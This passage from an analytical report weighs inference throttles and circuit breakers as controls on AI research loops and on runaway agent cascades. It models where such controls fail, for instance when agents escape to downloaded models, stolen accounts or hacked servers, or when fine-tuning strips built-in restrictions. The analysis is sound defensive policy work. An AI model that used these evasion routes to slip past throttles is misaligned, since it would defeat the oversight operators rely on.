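- how much better algorithms raise a model's capability, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. For that, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase at about 9%, based on engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. They call this a rough calculation, and they think the figure has been rising.

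In their account, research effort comes from human researchers, computing for experiments and inference for AI agents. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on inference indicates how strongly research effort responds to changes in inference. With a share of 10%, for example, 1% less inference means 0.1% less research effort. If that relationship held for very large cuts, a tenfold throttle would have these effects:

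| Inference's share of research spending | Research effort left after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 32% |

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share at any company, and they think it is probably still low compared with salaries and experiments. But it is growing fast. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started under 1%, because it can't exceed 100% now.

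A real throttle would slow research more than the table shows if researchers had come to depend on agents for work that nobody else can do. It could slow research less if the company moved chips from inference to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. A limit on inference alone would not restrict either.

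Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for diseases:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

The strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research is *a*, the share of that gain that survives testing, training and release is *χ*, and *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. When *R* is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones in later models, and when it is below 1, the effects fade. In Burtsev's basic model, more computing or more researchers speed up progress but don't change *R*. A throttle would therefore slow the loop without stopping it from amplifying itself, much as a limit on connections slows a worm that is still growing exponentially.

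The time between one model and its successor also limits the loop. If *τ* is that delay, *λ* the rate at which the effect of a small improvement grows, and *m* the laboratory's research pace multiplied by *σ*, then

*λ* + *m* = *mR*e^(−*λτ*).

The illustrative table shows how long the effect of an improvement takes to double when *R* = 1.5 and the delay is six months.

| Laboratory | Doubling time at full pace | Doubling time when research runs ten times slower |
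|---|---|---|
| Very fast research (*m* = 20 a year) | 11 months | 20 months |
| Slower research (*m* = 2 a year) | 20 months | 8 years |

The throttle slows the fastest laboratory least, because that laboratory is mostly waiting for its next model to be ready. In this example, extra research could not bring the doubling time below about ten months. A throttle would have a larger effect if it also lengthened the wait, for instance by slowing the agents that test new models.

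These timescales make the research loop a poor target for an emergency throttle, because a week of slow inference would have little effect on a process that takes months. A standing cap would have more effect, and it would also reduce the revenue that companies use to buy chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate feedback loop. Requiring people to check AI-written research before it goes into the next model could lower *χ*, which a slowdown can't do, and so lower *R*.

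Burtsev also shows that laboratories can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none has one alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains as much from the other's improvements as from its own. Their combined number is 1.2. Slowing one laboratory would delay the loop, but halving what they gain from each other would lower the number to 0.9 and end the amplification.

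### Services that react to one another

Two automated services can destabilize each other without either malfunctioning. For example, two competing pricing agents may keep raising their prices in response to each other. If each round of reactions makes the disturbance 20% larger, it grows tenfold in about 13 rounds. At one round a minute, that takes 13 minutes. A tenfold slowdown would stretch this to a little over two hours, but the disturbance would still grow by 20% each round.

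Slowing inference can end such a loop when a process outside it runs at a speed that doesn't depend on the agents. In the freight example, trucks finish their deliveries and become available again at the same rate however fast the agents write. If the agents take an hour to react instead of a few minutes, enough trucks may come free to ease the shortage before the next round of false bookings. The same applies to the removal threshold.

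Gruetzemacher sorts accidental failures by how fast and tightly linked the systems are and by how deeply people have built them into infrastructure. In what he calls a cascade event, the systems are fast and tightly linked but not yet deeply embedded, and he compares it to a flash crash in a financial market. When the systems are also deeply embedded, their interaction can look like deliberate hostility although nobody intends it. A throttle seems best suited to the cascade event, because operators can still restore normal service without dismantling something a country depends on.

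A throttle could have serious side effects. Software that calls an AI service usually gives up after a set time and tries again. If a reply normally takes eight seconds and the software waits 30, a tenfold slowdown makes every reply arrive too late. The retries then add load to a service that is already slow. An operator could avoid this by announcing the slowdown in a machine-readable form, or by refusing some requests immediately instead of answering all of them late.

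A throttle at one company also leaves its competitors' agents running at full speed. Those agents would act on current information while the slowed ones acted on old information, and they might exploit the difference. A stock exchange avoids this by halting trading for everybody at once. The circuit breakers that Barnett and colleagues propose would work the same way, and would also cover the many automated systems that don't use language models.

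Lifting the throttle is also risky, because every service would resume with a backlog. Gruetzemacher recommends that systems return in a restricted "safe mode" until people have confirmed that the cause is gone. He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems if the breakers themselves fail. Under the same rule, a throttle would stop inference if its control software failed, rather than let it run at full speed.

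A copy cap would do little against this kind of cascade, because each firm may run only one or two agents.

### Launched code, machinery and people

Once a program like the Slammer worm is running, it needs no model, so neither cap affects it. The same is true of physical breakdowns. If agents overload part of a power grid, the failure spreads at a speed that doesn't depend on how fast the agents generate tokens. Slowing the agents could prevent them from making another mistake, but protection against the spreading failure has to be built into the grid. Gruetzemacher cites existing protections, such as rules that disconnect equipment when a grid's frequency becomes abnormal and systems that shut down a nuclear reactor within moments.

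People can also keep a cascade going. Christiano expected frightened people to worsen the breakdown he described, and how fast they act depends on news and phone calls. If drivers queue for fuel because they have heard that deliveries are failing, slowing the delivery agents won't shorten the queues and may lengthen them if the slowdown is reported. A throttle does slow this kind of panic where people let agents decide, for example if thousands of household agents start stockpiling on the same rumour.

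A throttle would not break a deadlock, in which agents are stuck waiting for one another. Suppose a hospital's agent won't pay until a supplier confirms the stock, the supplier's agent won't confirm until it sees a payment guarantee, and the bank's agent won't issue the guarantee until the hospital confirms the delivery. None of them generates tokens while waiting, so slowing them changes nothing, and extra hours only leave the hospital without its supplies for longer. Somebody has to notice the loop and override one of the conditions.

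### When the throttle misses some of the agents

Balthrop and colleagues mention that infections could spread more easily if only some machines had a throttle. The size of the loss is easy to work out. Suppose that a throttle slows a share *c* of the agents by a factor *k*, and that every agent, slowed or not, recruits at random from the whole population. The cascade then grows at

*c*/*k* + (1 − *c*)

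times its original rate. If the throttle slows 90% of agents tenfold, growth falls to 0.09 + 0.1 = 19% of its original rate, not to 10%. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the unslowed agents in place of the serial work. However deep the throttle, the growth rate can't fall below 1 − *c*, so 90% coverage never delays a cascade more than tenfold.

The table applies this to the earlier cascade, which grows from 50 agents to 50,000 in 60 hours at full speed.

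| Share of agents that the throttle reaches | Hours if it slows them 10 times | Hours if it slows them 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 109 | 118 |
| 90% | 315 | 549 |
| 99% | 549 | 3,005 |
| 100% | 598 | 5,980 |

If a throttle covers half the agents, making it ten times deeper adds only nine hours of delay. An operator with 90% coverage gains as much by raising coverage to 99% as by making the throttle ten times deeper, and wider coverage doesn't worsen service for customers who are already throttled.

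Random mixing is an optimistic assumption. Agents that can choose would favor recruits that respond quickly, and agents outside the throttle may share software or hardware that makes it easier to reach one another. If 5 of the original 50 agents are unslowed and recruit only other unslowed agents, doubling every six hours as before, they reach 50,000 after 80 hours. The 45 slowed agents have grown to about 110 by then. In this case, 90% coverage delays the cascade by 20 hours, compared with 255 hours under random mixing.

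Moore and colleagues measured how much a small gap matters, although they tested blocking a worm's traffic, which is more severe than slowing it. They simulated a worm spreading among 338,652 computers, using a map of the internet from the day Code-Red broke out. In the simulation, participating networks recognised the worm and started blocking it within two hours.

| Who blocks the worm | Routes between computers covered | Computers infected after 24 hours |
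|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks, chosen at random | 75% | More than 25% |
| The 20 best-connected networks | 95% | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected networks | 98% | Less than 5% |

The best-connected networks carry other networks' traffic, so a few of them cover more routes than thousands of customers do. Similarly, getting a handful of AI providers to slow their models would cover more agents than asking each customer to do it.

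Even very high coverage failed against faster worms. When the 100 best-connected networks took part in blocking, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still reached at least 18% of the vulnerable computers within a day, even if blocking began less than a second after detection. The worm infected enough machines early on to keep spreading through the few open routes.

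The same simulations show why slowing and blocking work well together. With every network taking part, responders had two hours to start blocking a worm as fast as Code-Red, about 18 minutes for one ten times as fast, and two minutes for one a hundred times as fast. Slowing the fastest worm tenfold would have given them about 18 minutes instead of two, enough time for a person to look at an alarm. When the networks blocked infected computers by address, they had to react to Code-Red within 20 minutes, because every new infection needed a new entry on the list. Recognising the worm's code once was enough to block it everywhere. Suspending AI agents' accounts one by one has the same weakness as blocking addresses, and blocking a recognisable pattern of behaviour is closer to recognising the worm's code.

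### Downloaded models and stolen computers

The agents that a throttle misses are likely to be the ones that run outside the large AI providers.

| Where the model runs | Who could slow it |
|---|---|
| At its developer, through a paid or stolen account | The developer |
| On rented cloud computers, from downloaded weights | The cloud company, if it knows what the customer is running |
| On hacked servers | The owner of the servers, after noticing the break-in |
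| On personal computers | Each owner separately |

Stolen accounts reduce a throttle's coverage the least, because the model stays with the provider. But they weaken per-customer limits, since an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Ansari lists this among the threats to inference controls.

Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Those ratings apply to large commercial providers and assume a cooperative operator and users with low or moderate skills. Ansari rates none of the methods as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its built-in restrictions by training it further. Limits enforced by a provider's platform, such as a speed cap, can survive this training, but a speed cap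 stops applying if the model is moved to another platform.

Downloaded models are weaker than the best hosted ones, so agents running on them may spread more slowly. Suppose the five unslowed agents run on a downloaded model and spread half as fast, doubling every 12 hours. With a tenfold throttle on all hosted models, the cascade would then reach 50,000 agents after about 160 hours, compared with 60 hours without the throttle and 598 if it reached every agent. Responders would have to use the extra 100 hours to find the unslowed group's machines and get their owners or cloud companies to disconnect them.

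A throttle can also drive users to systems it doesn't cover. Ansari cites an argument that restricting access to models without also controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. A customer whose agents become ten times slower has a good reason to run a downloaded model instead. Few firms could switch during an emergency throttle of two or three days, but under a standing cap they would have months.
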